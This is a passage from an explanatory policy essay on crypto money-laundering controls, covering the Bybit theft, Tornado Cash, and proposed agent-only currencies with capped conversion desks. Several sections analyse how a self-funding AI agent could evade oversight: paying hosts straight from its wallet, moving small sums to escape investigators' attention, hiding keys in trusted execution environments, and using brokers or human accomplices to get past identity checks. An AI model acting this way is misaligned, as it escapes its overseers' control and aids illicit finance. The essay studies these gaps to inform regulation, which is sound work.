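Large exchanges have had the same problem. OKX, one of the world's largest, is based in the Seychelles. It officially barred American customers but served them anyway, and until November 2022 it let customers open accounts and trade without an identity check. Even after it introduced checks, staff told some Americans how to give false information. In February 2025 it pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. The rules eventually worked, but for about five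 years anyone, including a program, could have used OKX as an off-ramp without giving a name.

### How much criminal money moves through crypto

The tracing company Chainalysis estimates that addresses linked to crime received at least $154 billion in crypto during 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026). Stablecoins made up 84% of this, compared with 63% in Chainalysis's report a year earlier. The total was less than 1% of all crypto transaction volume. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* (2026) puts the total at $158 billion and the share at 1.2% of the volume TRM could attribute to known parties.

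Chainalysis identifies addresses that belong to groups such as thieves, scammers and sanctioned organisations, then adds up what those addresses receive. According to its report, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis identifies some owners from documents and others from patterns of transactions that suggest who controls an address. The total generally leaves out ordinary crimes paid for in crypto, such as a drug sale, because the payments look like any others on the ledger. It also leaves out Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom.

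The estimates rise as Chainalysis identifies more addresses. It first put the 2023 total at $24.2 billion and a year later at $46.1 billion. Its figure for 2024 rose from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion by January 2026, according to Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*. A fair comparison between two years has to allow for these revisions, because the estimate for the later year has had less time to rise.

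Much of the jump in 2025 came from governments evading sanctions. *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) reports that sanctioned entities received 694% more crypto than the year before. A7A5, a stablecoin backed by Russian roubles, processed more than $93 billion in its first year. If the $154 billion includes all of that, everything else comes to about $61 billion, not much more than the revised total for 2024. Transaction volume counts a token each time it changes hands, so the $93 billion may count the same money more than once.

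Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, thinks the estimates are far too low because tracing companies report only what they could defend in court. An academic test of Chainalysis's data found false positive rates of 0.15% or less. But the software recognised only 25% of the known addresses of one criminal mixer, and 79% and 95% of those of two illegal marketplaces.

Marrinan's own rough figure of $110 billion a year in crypto scam losses is less reliable. He starts from $16.6 billion that he says crypto scam victims reported to the FBI, and assumes that 85% of victims never report. But $16.6 billion was the FBI's 2024 total for all internet crime, and complaints involving crypto made up about $9.3 billion of it. His method would give $62 billion from that smaller figure. Both estimates also depend on the assumption that victims who don't report lose as much on average as those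 who do.

These figures don't measure what anti-money-laundering rules prevent. They could rise because criminals are doing better, because governments have sanctioned more organisations, or because tracing has improved. They also wouldn't include an agent that earned tokens lawfully and spent them on a server, even if nobody knew who ran the agent.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.46 billion, mostly in ETH, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in the largest crypto theft on record. They had tampered with the software of an outside wallet provider, so Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer.

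The FBI blamed North Korea five days after the Bybit theft. Its notice, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), listed 51 Ethereum addresses connected to the hackers and asked exchanges and other crypto companies to block money from those addresses. By then the hackers had converted some of the money to bitcoin and other tokens and spread it over thousands of addresses.

Two months later, investigators could still trace most of the money, but very little of it had been frozen. *27% of Bybit Hacked Funds Have 'Gone Dark'* (Devitt, 2025) reports figures from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou: about 69% was still traceable, investigators had lost track of more than 27% after it passed through mixers and services that move tokens between blockchains, and 3.84% was frozen.

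Anti-money-laundering rules work by regulating companies. ETH and bitcoin have no issuer that could freeze them, so investigators have to wait until the money reaches an exchange or another business that will cooperate.

Bybit (2026) announced in August that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians had frozen a further $30.5 million, together 5.4% of the theft. In April 2025, 3.84% was already frozen, so the next 16 months of tracing, lawsuits and police work added only about $25 million. Bybit has also sued North Korea in a US court and won an order that forbids the unidentified holders of certain stolen assets from moving them. The order may help if the assets reach a company that obeys American courts, but it can't force a North Korean launderer to hand over a private key.

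Authorities did shut down some of the services involved. German police closed eXch, an exchange that let people swap tokens without identifying themselves, and German and Swiss authorities later disrupted Cryptomixer, a mixing service. These actions should make the next theft somewhat harder to launder, but they haven't visibly reduced the number of attempts. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026) cites the tracing company Elliptic, which recorded twice as many thefts in January 2026 as in January 2025.

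### Brokers without licences

The FBI expected the hackers to eventually convert the stolen tokens into ordinary currency. Using licensed exchanges would be risky, so North Korea relies heavily on informal brokers. The brokers take on the job of getting the tokens into the banking system, presumably for a fee.

Crypto laundering has become a large industry. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in crypto in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion through nearly 1,800 wallets. A Senate Banking Committee advisory quotes TRM Labs' figure of over $100 billion for the same kind of network. The large difference suggests that the two companies are counting different things.

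Huione, a Cambodian financial group, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, according to American authorities. At least $37 million of this came from North Korean hacks, at least $36 million from crypto investment scams and about $300 million from other online scams. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. FATF treats the freeze as the direct cause of the launch.

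The United States responded in October 2025 by barring American banks from handling business for Huione. The ban shows that governments' strongest power is still their ability to threaten banks, because a group that wants dollars in significant amounts needs somebody with access to one.

Unlicensed brokers matter for agents because they offer a way to get ordinary money without passing an identity check. An agent could sell its stablecoins to a broker, who would have no more reason to ask whether the seller is software than whether ETH is stolen. The agent might have to accept a poor price and couldn't sue if the broker kept the tokens, but North Korea uses these brokers even though it can't sue them either.

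### Tornado Cash and code without an operator

These brokers and exchanges are run by people, whom the police can arrest if they can reach them. Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, raised the question of what governments can do when a service has no operator.

People use Tornado Cash to break the public link between two addresses. Users deposit fixed amounts into a shared pool run by smart contracts. They can later withdraw to a new address by submitting a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. This helps thieves hide stolen funds, but it also helps people who are paid in crypto keep their employers from seeing everything they buy. In 2020 the developers gave up control of the pool contracts, so nobody could change them or switch them off.

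In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Americans could no longer use it legally. The website went offline, the software host GitHub removed the code, and Circle froze USDC at the listed addresses. The smart contracts kept working for anyone with suitable software.

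Six users sued, with funding from Coinbase, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something an owner can control and keep others from using. No one could control the service's unchangeable contracts or keep others from using them, so they weren't property and the Treasury couldn't block them. The judges acknowledged the harm that criminals did with the service but said that updating the 1977 law was a job for Congress.

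The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and a lower court then barred it from enforcing the original sanctions. FinCEN proposed a rule on mixers in October 2023 but scrapped it in October 2026, according to Pape's *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*.

Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the founders of Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They argued that he and his partners had run Tornado Cash as a business, maintained its website and profited from it while knowing that North Korean hackers were using it. Storm's lawyers argued that he had written software, never held anyone's money, and couldn't have stopped the hackers.

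In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of the unlicensed-business charge, which carries up to five years in prison. It couldn't agree on the other two charges, so prosecutors are free to try them again. That month, a senior Justice Department official said that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime, and that the department would not bring new charges of this kind against developers of truly decentralised software that never takes control of users' money. Storm asked the judge in September to overturn his conviction. In 2024 a Dutch court had sentenced another of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years for money laundering. He appealed.

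FATF makes a similar distinction to the American appeals court. Its standard covers a decentralised service if somebody controls it, even when that person is hard to identify, but doesn't cover one that nobody controls. But regulators rarely find the controllers. Of 142 jurisdictions, 132 have not identified any decentralised service on their territory that falls under the standard. Two jurisdictions have licensed such a service, and one has taken enforcement action.

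Governments therefore had little success against the code itself, but the sanctions probably changed how people used it. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, used to send 10% to 15% of their laundered money through mixers each quarter. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* found that this share fell substantially in 2024 and credited sanctions and police action against Tornado Cash and two other mixers. Many of the gangs switched to services that move tokens between blockchains, so at least part of the decline was money moving by a different route.

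### Two verdicts on whether the rules work

Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering, gave perhaps the harshest assessment of anti-money-laundering rules as a whole, not just those for crypto. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) compared what authorities recover because of the rules with estimates of what criminals earn. It concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost banks and their customers more than $100 for each dollar recovered.

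Both numbers in Pol's fraction are uncertain. Nobody knows what criminals earn worldwide, and authorities seldom record whether a seizure began with a bank's report or an ordinary police investigation. According to Europol's 2023 assessment of financial crime, authorities in the European Union confiscate just under 2% of the yearly proceeds of organised crime. This is higher than Pol's figure but doesn't contradict it, because it counts all confiscations, including those unrelated to anti-money-laundering rules.

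A better objection is that recovered money measures only part of what the rules are for. Identity checks may also deter crime or give prosecutors the evidence to convict criminals, and neither benefit would appear in Pol's fraction. But his critics then have to show that the rules deter crime, and they can't observe how much crime there would be without them.

Crypto offers some evidence, because its ledgers are public and permanent. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Years later, investigators traced the coins to exchange accounts and a Walmart gift card connected to a New York couple, Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan. Agents found the keys in Lichtenstein's online storage, and in 2022 they seized about 94,000 of the coins, worth $3.6 billion. That is nearly four-fifths of the stolen bitcoin, compared with 5.4% of the money taken from Bybit. Investigators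 could trace the coins in both cases, but only the Bitfinex thief lived where American agents could arrest him.

Checks at off-ramps helped in that case by attaching names to addresses. They also helped in Nigeria, where investigators used an international network of financial intelligence units to find out who owned several offshore exchanges and who was behind suspicious wallets, according to FATF. Burns Koven (2026), of Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee that blockchain tracing can also find further victims and help to recover their money, which is hard to do with cash.

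Ransomware provides the best evidence of deterrence. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* found that victims paid about $814 million in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. Payments to LockBit, a gang British and American police disrupted early in 2024, fell by about 79% in the second half of the year. Gangs were also leaving more of their money in personal wallets than ever. Chainalysis attributes this to fear that the police would catch them if they cashed out.

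Several other things changed at the same time. For example, more victims had good backups and refused to pay, which has nothing to do with money laundering. Chainalysis sells tracing software to police forces, so it has a reason to think that tracing works. In 2024, 39% of ransomware money still went to centralised exchanges, slightly more than the average since 2020, so the companies the rules cover remained the gangs' most important off-ramp.

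Pol's estimate and the recovery cases are compatible. The rules seem to recover only a small part of criminal money overall, but they are much more effective against someone who has attracted the attention of a capable police force and lives within its reach. Police may not give a thousand small thefts the attention they give a large one.

### Criminals who want dollars and agents that may not

The strategy assumes that people will eventually want bank money. Regulators can largely ignore transfers between self-held wallets if the tokens must later pass through an exchange that checks identities. This has been a reasonable assumption about criminals. Ransomware gangs want to buy cars and apartments, and although some arms dealers accept USDT, many of the North Korean government's suppliers don't.

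An agent that pays for its own computing in stablecoins may never need to use an exchange. Its suppliers face the exchange's checks instead, and they can pass honestly because they have done nothing wrong.

Deterrence also works differently on AI agents. Chainalysis reasonably counts it as a success when ransomware gangs are afraid to cash out, because money stuck in a wallet is little use to a person who wants to buy a house. An agent can still use that money to pay its hosting bill directly from the wallet. A court also can't send an agent to prison. A capable agent might avoid actions that would get its tokens frozen or its server turned off, but it could do this by avoiding detection while still breaking the law.

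Such an agent would be safer still if it moved only small sums. The processor in the earlier example costs $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year. About $1.38 billion from the Bybit theft has been neither recovered nor frozen, enough to rent nearly 79,000 of these processors for a year. Companies and police forces in several countries spent 18 months chasing the stolen money and recovered or froze 5.4% of it. They would be unlikely to spend even a week on an agent that moved $48 a day, the rent for one processor, unless it had hurt somebody.

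Some of these lessons apply to AI agents. Public ledgers would help investigators who knew an agent's address to work out what it had bought and from whom. The Bitfinex case suggests that they might also recover its money by finding its key, which has to be stored somewhere. If the key is on an ordinary server, police who find the server may find the key too, but a key inside a trusted execution environment would be much harder to extract.

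The Tornado Cash ruling is a limited precedent for agents because it protected contracts that nobody could control. Whoever has the key to an agent's wallet can spend the tokens and stop everyone else from spending them, which makes the tokens look much more like property. But the sanctions law also applies only if a foreign person or organisation has an interest in that property, and an agent with no operator is neither a person nor an organisation. A court might decide that the tokens still belong to whoever started the agent, but no American appeals court has yet had to rule on this.

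In one respect, an agent built on a large language model is also easier to stop than Tornado Cash, a mixer whose contracts no single company can remove from Ethereum. The agent needs far more computing than a blockchain can provide, so it depends on a host that can turn it off.

This suggests applying FATF's strategy to companies that sell computing. Recommendation 15 reaches criminals through exchanges because they can't easily get dollars without one. A self-funding agent needs to buy computing, so a rule that made hosting companies identify customers who pay in crypto would reach it even if it never cashed out.

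A hosting rule would probably develop the same gaps as the crypto rules. Offshore hosts would advertise that they ask no questions, resellers would rent servers under their own names and pass them on, and countries would take years to enforce the laws they passed. FATF adopted its crypto standard in 2018, and 65% of the jurisdictions that assessors have rated still fall well short of it. At that pace, a hosting rule would not be in force across most of the world until well into the 2030s.

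Computing providers could be easier to regulate than informal currency brokers. A fairly small number of companies own most of the expensive processors needed to run the most capable models, whereas almost anyone with a phone and some cash can become a broker. Regulators could cover much of the supply by starting with the largest providers. But an agent that can do its work with a small open model on a cheap machine would be about as hard to shut out as the brokers are.

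## Agent-only currencies and controlled conversion

An agent can often spend a stablecoin without using a regulated exchange. If agents had a currency that nobody outside their markets accepted, most of its value would have to be converted into ordinary money at an exchange before it could affect the human economy. Whoever ran that exchange could check identities and limit conversions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a currency of this kind, and companies have run similar ones for people in games and virtual worlds.

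### What the currency is meant to do

Tomašev and colleagues expect an agent currency to partly insulate the rest of the economy from agents' very fast trading. If the currency collapsed in a flash crash, people who held only dollars would lose nothing directly. Operators could still exchange it, for instance to give an agent a computing budget or to pay for something in the physical world. Regulators would have to make sure this exchange didn't make the agent economy more permeable than intended, perhaps with some human oversight.

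The proposal doesn't specify who would run the exchange, who could use it, how much they could convert, or at what rate. If the issuer promises a dollar for every credit, a panic among agents becomes a run on its reserves, whereas with a floating rate the holders bear the loss. Linden dollars, the currency of the virtual world Second Life, float against the US dollar on an exchange called LindeX. Second Life's owner, Linden Lab, says it doesn't intervene, and the rate moved by about 5% in the first seven months of 2025, according to modemworld.me's *An Update from Linden Lab* (2025).

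Tomašev and colleagues also want the currency to make bargaining fairer. Each user would receive the same number of credits, so that their agents could bid for shared computing or data with equal purchasing power. This would fail if rich users could buy as many extra credits as they liked, so purchases would need limits, in addition to the limits on sales needed for containment. Someone with 1,000 agents could also claim 1,000 users' credits. To prevent this, the paper suggests proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human being, and a limit on conversion needs the same protection.

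### A minimal conversion desk

Suppose one credit is nominally worth a dollar. A simple desk could have five rules:

1. Agents can earn and spend credits, but only their operators can convert them.
2. The desk verifies an operator's identity before the first payout and pays only into an account in that operator's name.
3. Each operator can convert up to 500 credits a day, however many agents they run.
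4. The desk keeps a fee of 5%.
5. The desk can suspend a payout, an account or all conversion.

The fifth rule is for emergencies. If prices among agents collapsed overnight, the desk could stay closed until someone understood why.

Second Life already has most of these controls. Users can register and trade there without showing identity documents, but Linden Lab requires documents to verify their identity before they withdraw dollars. It pays only to a PayPal or Skrill account that the user controls, charges 5% with a minimum of $3, and limits each withdrawal to $9,999. Most withdrawals take five to ten business days, which gives staff time to notice stolen money. Linden Lab's *New Adjustments to Monthly Process Credit Limits* adds a monthly limit that depends on the account.

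These terms vary between companies. VRChat, another virtual world, charges creators only 1.5% to cash out, but requires them to have at least 30,000 of its credits first. Both companies use the payment firm Tilia.

In the United States, the desk would normally count as a money transmitter under FinCEN (2013) guidance and take on a transmitter's legal duties. Kelly (2022) notes that anti-money-laundering practice covers convertible virtual currencies but not non-convertible ones. Companies therefore have an incentive to forbid conversion instead of opening a supervised desk, because they may then avoid these duties even if their users trade the currency for dollars elsewhere.

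### Q coins

FATF's *Virtual Currencies* (2014) warned about this kind of trade. It defines a currency as convertible if people can exchange it for ordinary money in practice, whether or not any law guarantees it. A non-convertible currency is meant for one game or website, and its rules forbid such exchange, but it effectively becomes convertible if a large enough black market develops. FATF listed Linden dollars as convertible and Tencent's Q coins as non-convertible, although people had sold Q coins for cash years earlier.

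Tencent, a Chinese internet company, designed Q coins in 2002 so that users of its QQ messaging service could buy ringtones, virtual gifts and game items. It sold them for one yuan each. Fowler and Qin (2007) report in *QQ*, a Wall Street Journal article, that game sites outside Tencent began to accept the coins in 2006. Some shoppers reportedly used them to buy CDs and makeup, and gamblers used them to turn online winnings into cash. Small online shops sold the coins for about 0.8 yuan. The seller either transferred them to the buyer's account or handed over the username and password of an account that held them. A limit on transfers can't stop people from selling accounts this way, and an agent could do the same by selling a private key.

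In early 2007, 14 Chinese ministries and the central bank told companies to stop the trade. Tencent reduced how many coins users could transfer, stopped converting game winnings into coins, and sued the shopping site Taobao for allowing sales. People kept trading, and one trader said the controls had made coins scarcer and raised their price by 70% in a few weeks. If 0.8 yuan was the price after this rise, a coin had previously sold for about 0.47 yuan, so the controls increased the reward for anyone who could still get coins out.

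China issued broader rules in June 2009. Users could spend a game currency only on virtual goods and services from its issuer, according to China Daily's *China bars use of virtual money for real goods trading* (2009). With approval, separate companies could still run marketplaces where users traded game currencies, according to a summary in the law firm Han Kun's newsletter, *汉坤专递* (2009). Sellers there had to register under their real names and link a Chinese bank account in the same name. An issuer that didn't support such trading had to disable transfers between accounts.

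China therefore checked the identity of the person taking money out, much as the minimal desk would. But the definition of virtual currency excluded game items such as costumes and weapons, so players could still trade those. In 2010, fourteen government bodies issued another notice telling game companies not to let users buy real goods with virtual currency, as Marbridge Daily's *Chinese Government Issues Virtual Currency Regulations* (2010) reports. They may have repeated the rule because the 2009 rules hadn't fully worked.

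### Linden dollars

Linden Lab always let users exchange its currency for US dollars, but for years other companies did too. Its limits on new accounts sent honest customers to these competitors, some of whom were fraudsters. In the forum thread *Linden Dollar Traders on the Internet*, Sicling (2007) describes trying, as a new user, to buy enough Linden dollars to build a house. The official limit, which several users believed was there to prevent fraud, was too low, so Sicling paid an outside website $39.99 for 10,000 Linden dollars and waited 17 days for them. Other users in the thread had bought Linden dollars that turned out to be stolen, and Linden Lab had frozen their accounts.

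On 7 May 2013, less than two months after FinCEN published its guidance, Linden Lab emailed outside exchanges telling them to stop trading immediately. Hypergrid Business listed eleven that had already closed, and others soon followed. One exchange, Podex, had never asked its customers to register. Another, Cash Services, said that nearly half its business came through payment methods that Linden Lab didn't offer, such as text messages and prepaid cards. The ban removed an anonymous way to cash out, but it also made it harder for some ordinary users to buy Linden dollars.

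Linden Lab didn't say it was responding to FinCEN. The blog modemworld.me (2013) said the guidance might have influenced the decision but suggested other motives, including a fraud that Linden Lab had discovered. Linden Lab could also have wanted the commissions, which the blog put at around $500,000 for one outside exchange.

Ten days after the email, Linden Lab let five approved resellers sell Linden dollars, but not buy them from users, according to Hypergrid Business' *Podex, AnsheX, DXexchange down, other exchanges wait for good news*. Users then had several authorised ways to put money in but only one, LindeX, to take it out. The company ended the reseller programme in August 2015, making LindeX the only authorised place to buy Linden dollars too, according to modemworld.me's *Second Life L$ Authorised Reseller programme to close* (2015).

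This is the closest precedent for a conversion desk, and it has lasted for more than a decade, but it can't stop every private sale. A reader of modemworld.me pointed out in 2013 that a stranger can pay a user $10 outside Second Life in return for a transfer inside it.

### Counter-Strike keys

Players of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive bought keys from Valve, which runs the Steam game store, to open loot boxes containing random items. They could trade unused keys or resell them on Steam's marketplace. Valve never meant the keys to be money, but they were so easy to sell that they became something like a currency, according to WIN.gg.

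In October 2019 Valve announced that worldwide fraud networks were using CS:GO keys to cash out their gains. It believed that nearly all the keys being traded or resold by then came from fraud (Engadget, 2019). The fraudsters presumably bought keys with stolen cards and sold them to players for clean money. Valve responded by preventing newly bought keys from leaving the buyer's account. *Valve blocks CS:GO key resale* (bit-tech) reports that players could still transfer keys they already owned.

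The new rule made new keys useless as a currency, but players could still trade skins, which change how weapons look. CBS News reports that the market for Counter-Strike skins was worth more than $4.3 billion in March 2025. Players who sell a skin on Steam's own marketplace receive only store credit, but they can use the credit to buy Valve's hardware and resell it. They can also sell skins for cash on other websites.

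New York's attorney general sued Valve in February 2026, alleging among other things that it assists in these sales, including through outside marketplaces. Valve disputes the suit and opposes a ban on transferring items. Kotaku reports that Valve says it has locked more than a million accounts misused for gambling, fraud and theft, and has added waiting periods and a way to reverse trades.

Valve stopped players from transferring new keys, but the same restriction wouldn't work for an agent currency, because agents need to transfer credits to pay each other. Since the credits have to be transferable, a broker can receive them too.

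### Ten thousand credits and a broker

Suppose an operator has 10,000 credits. The desk converts 500 a day and keeps 5%, so the operator gets $9,500 over 20 days. A broker offers 90% of face value, or $9,000, immediately.

Waiting for the desk gains 5 percentage points, or $500, which is a good return because the average dollar arrives after about ten days. An ordinary company would usually do better to use the desk, even if it had to borrow money in the meantime. The broker's customers will mostly be operators who urgently need cash or expect the desk to suspend them. An operator who can't pass the identity check gets nothing from the desk, so might accept much less than 90% from the broker.

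The desk can change this choice by adjusting its cap and fee. The table assumes that the broker's offer stays at $9,000.

| Daily cap | Fee | Days to convert 10,000 credits | Desk pays | Gain over the broker | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 20 | $9,500 | $500 | $25 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 5 | $9,500 | $500 | $100 |
| 100 | 5% | 100 | $9,500 | $500 | $5 |
| 500 | 1% | 20 | $9,900 | $900 | $45 |
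| 500 | 10% | 20 | $9,000 | $0 | $0 |

At a 10% fee, nobody gains by waiting. A higher daily cap keeps more of the impatient operators using the desk, but it also lets money leave faster in a crisis. If 10,000 operators each converted as much as they could, $5 million a day would leave under a cap of 500, and $20 million under a cap of 2,000. The desk could also limit total conversions, but the queue would then be longest during a panic, when people are most willing to sell to a broker.

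The broker can then sell the credits to operators who need them for their agents. If it charges 95 cents each, it makes $500 and the buyers pay 5% less than face value. Nobody uses the desk, so its cap and identity check have no effect.

Alternatively, the broker can pay 20 people who passed the identity check to convert 500 credits each. The desk pays out $9,500 in one day, which leaves $500 to cover the 20 accomplices and the broker's profit. The original operator could also hire the accomplices directly and would get more than the broker offers if each charged less than $25. A daily cap therefore works only if accomplices are expensive or the desk is good at detecting them.

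The issuer could look for brokers in its records, but a sale of credits to a broker can look like ordinary trade. The operator's agent might "buy" a market report from the broker's agent for 10,000 credits, while the broker sends $9,000 to the operator's bank account. The issuer would see only the purchase, and there is no standard price for the report that would show the agent overpaid.

Confiscation may be a better deterrent. Suppose a buyer pays a broker $9,500 for 10,000 credits worth $1 each, and there is a 10% chance that the issuer will confiscate them as stolen. The credits are then worth $9,000 on average, so the discount isn't worth the risk. Some users in Sicling's thread had stopped using outside sellers for this reason. But confiscation also punishes people who didn't know they were buying stolen credits.

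### Agents that can live on credits

A conversion desk has little power over an agent that doesn't need dollars. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could use their currency to bid for computing power, private datasets and specialised tools, which are most of what a self-funding agent needs. If a hosting company accepted credits at a dollar each, the agent could rent the $2-an-hour processor from the earlier example for 48 credits a day without using the desk.

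The cap wouldn't restrict such an agent much even if its host accepted only dollars. The agent could convert 500 credits a day at a 5% fee and get $475, enough to rent nine of these processors. The identity check would be the main obstacle, but an accomplice could pass it.

The hosting company would need to convert its credits to pay for electricity and staff. If it earned 100,000 credits a day, converting one day's revenue would take 200 days under the daily cap of 500 credits, so the desk would have to give companies much higher limits. The company would pass the identity check honestly, but the desk would learn nothing about the agent that had bought the computing.

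Low conversion caps could also weaken the insulation the currency is meant to provide. Companies that had to wait months to convert their earnings would build up large balances of credits, and a crash in the agent economy could leave them unable to pay their staff.

The issuer could require an identified operator for every account that holds credits, as the Swiss plan for an allow-listed stablecoin does for wallets. Or it could follow China's 2009 rules and let agents spend credits only on the issuer's own services. Agents could then no longer hire one another, which would defeat the purpose of an agent economy.

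Operators would also have to choose to use the currency. Linden Lab and Valve own the places where their currencies are useful, so their users can't easily switch. Nobody owns the agent economy, so an operator who dislikes the conversion desk's cap can ask to be paid in USDC. Most would probably accept credits only if a law or a dominant platform required it, or if credits could buy something that dollars couldn't, such as priority on shared computers.
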